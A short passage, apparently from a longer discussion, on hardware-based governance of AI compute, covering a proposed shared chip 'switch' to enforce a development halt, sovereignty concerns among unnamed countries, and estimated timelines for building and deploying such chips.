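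*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has designed a shared switch in detail. Concerns about sovereignty may be harder to overcome than the technical problems. Countries with few chips have the least to lose from such a switch, so C would probably accept it long before A did. The switch would not affect D unless D's chips contained the same circuits.

Chips with these controls would also take years to arrive. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and another four years to bring enough into use, or five and a half to eight years in total. If work began on the first day of a five-year halt like Finke's, enough chips would be in use no sooner than six months after the halt ended. A restart before then would depend on inspectors who could reach the power supply.
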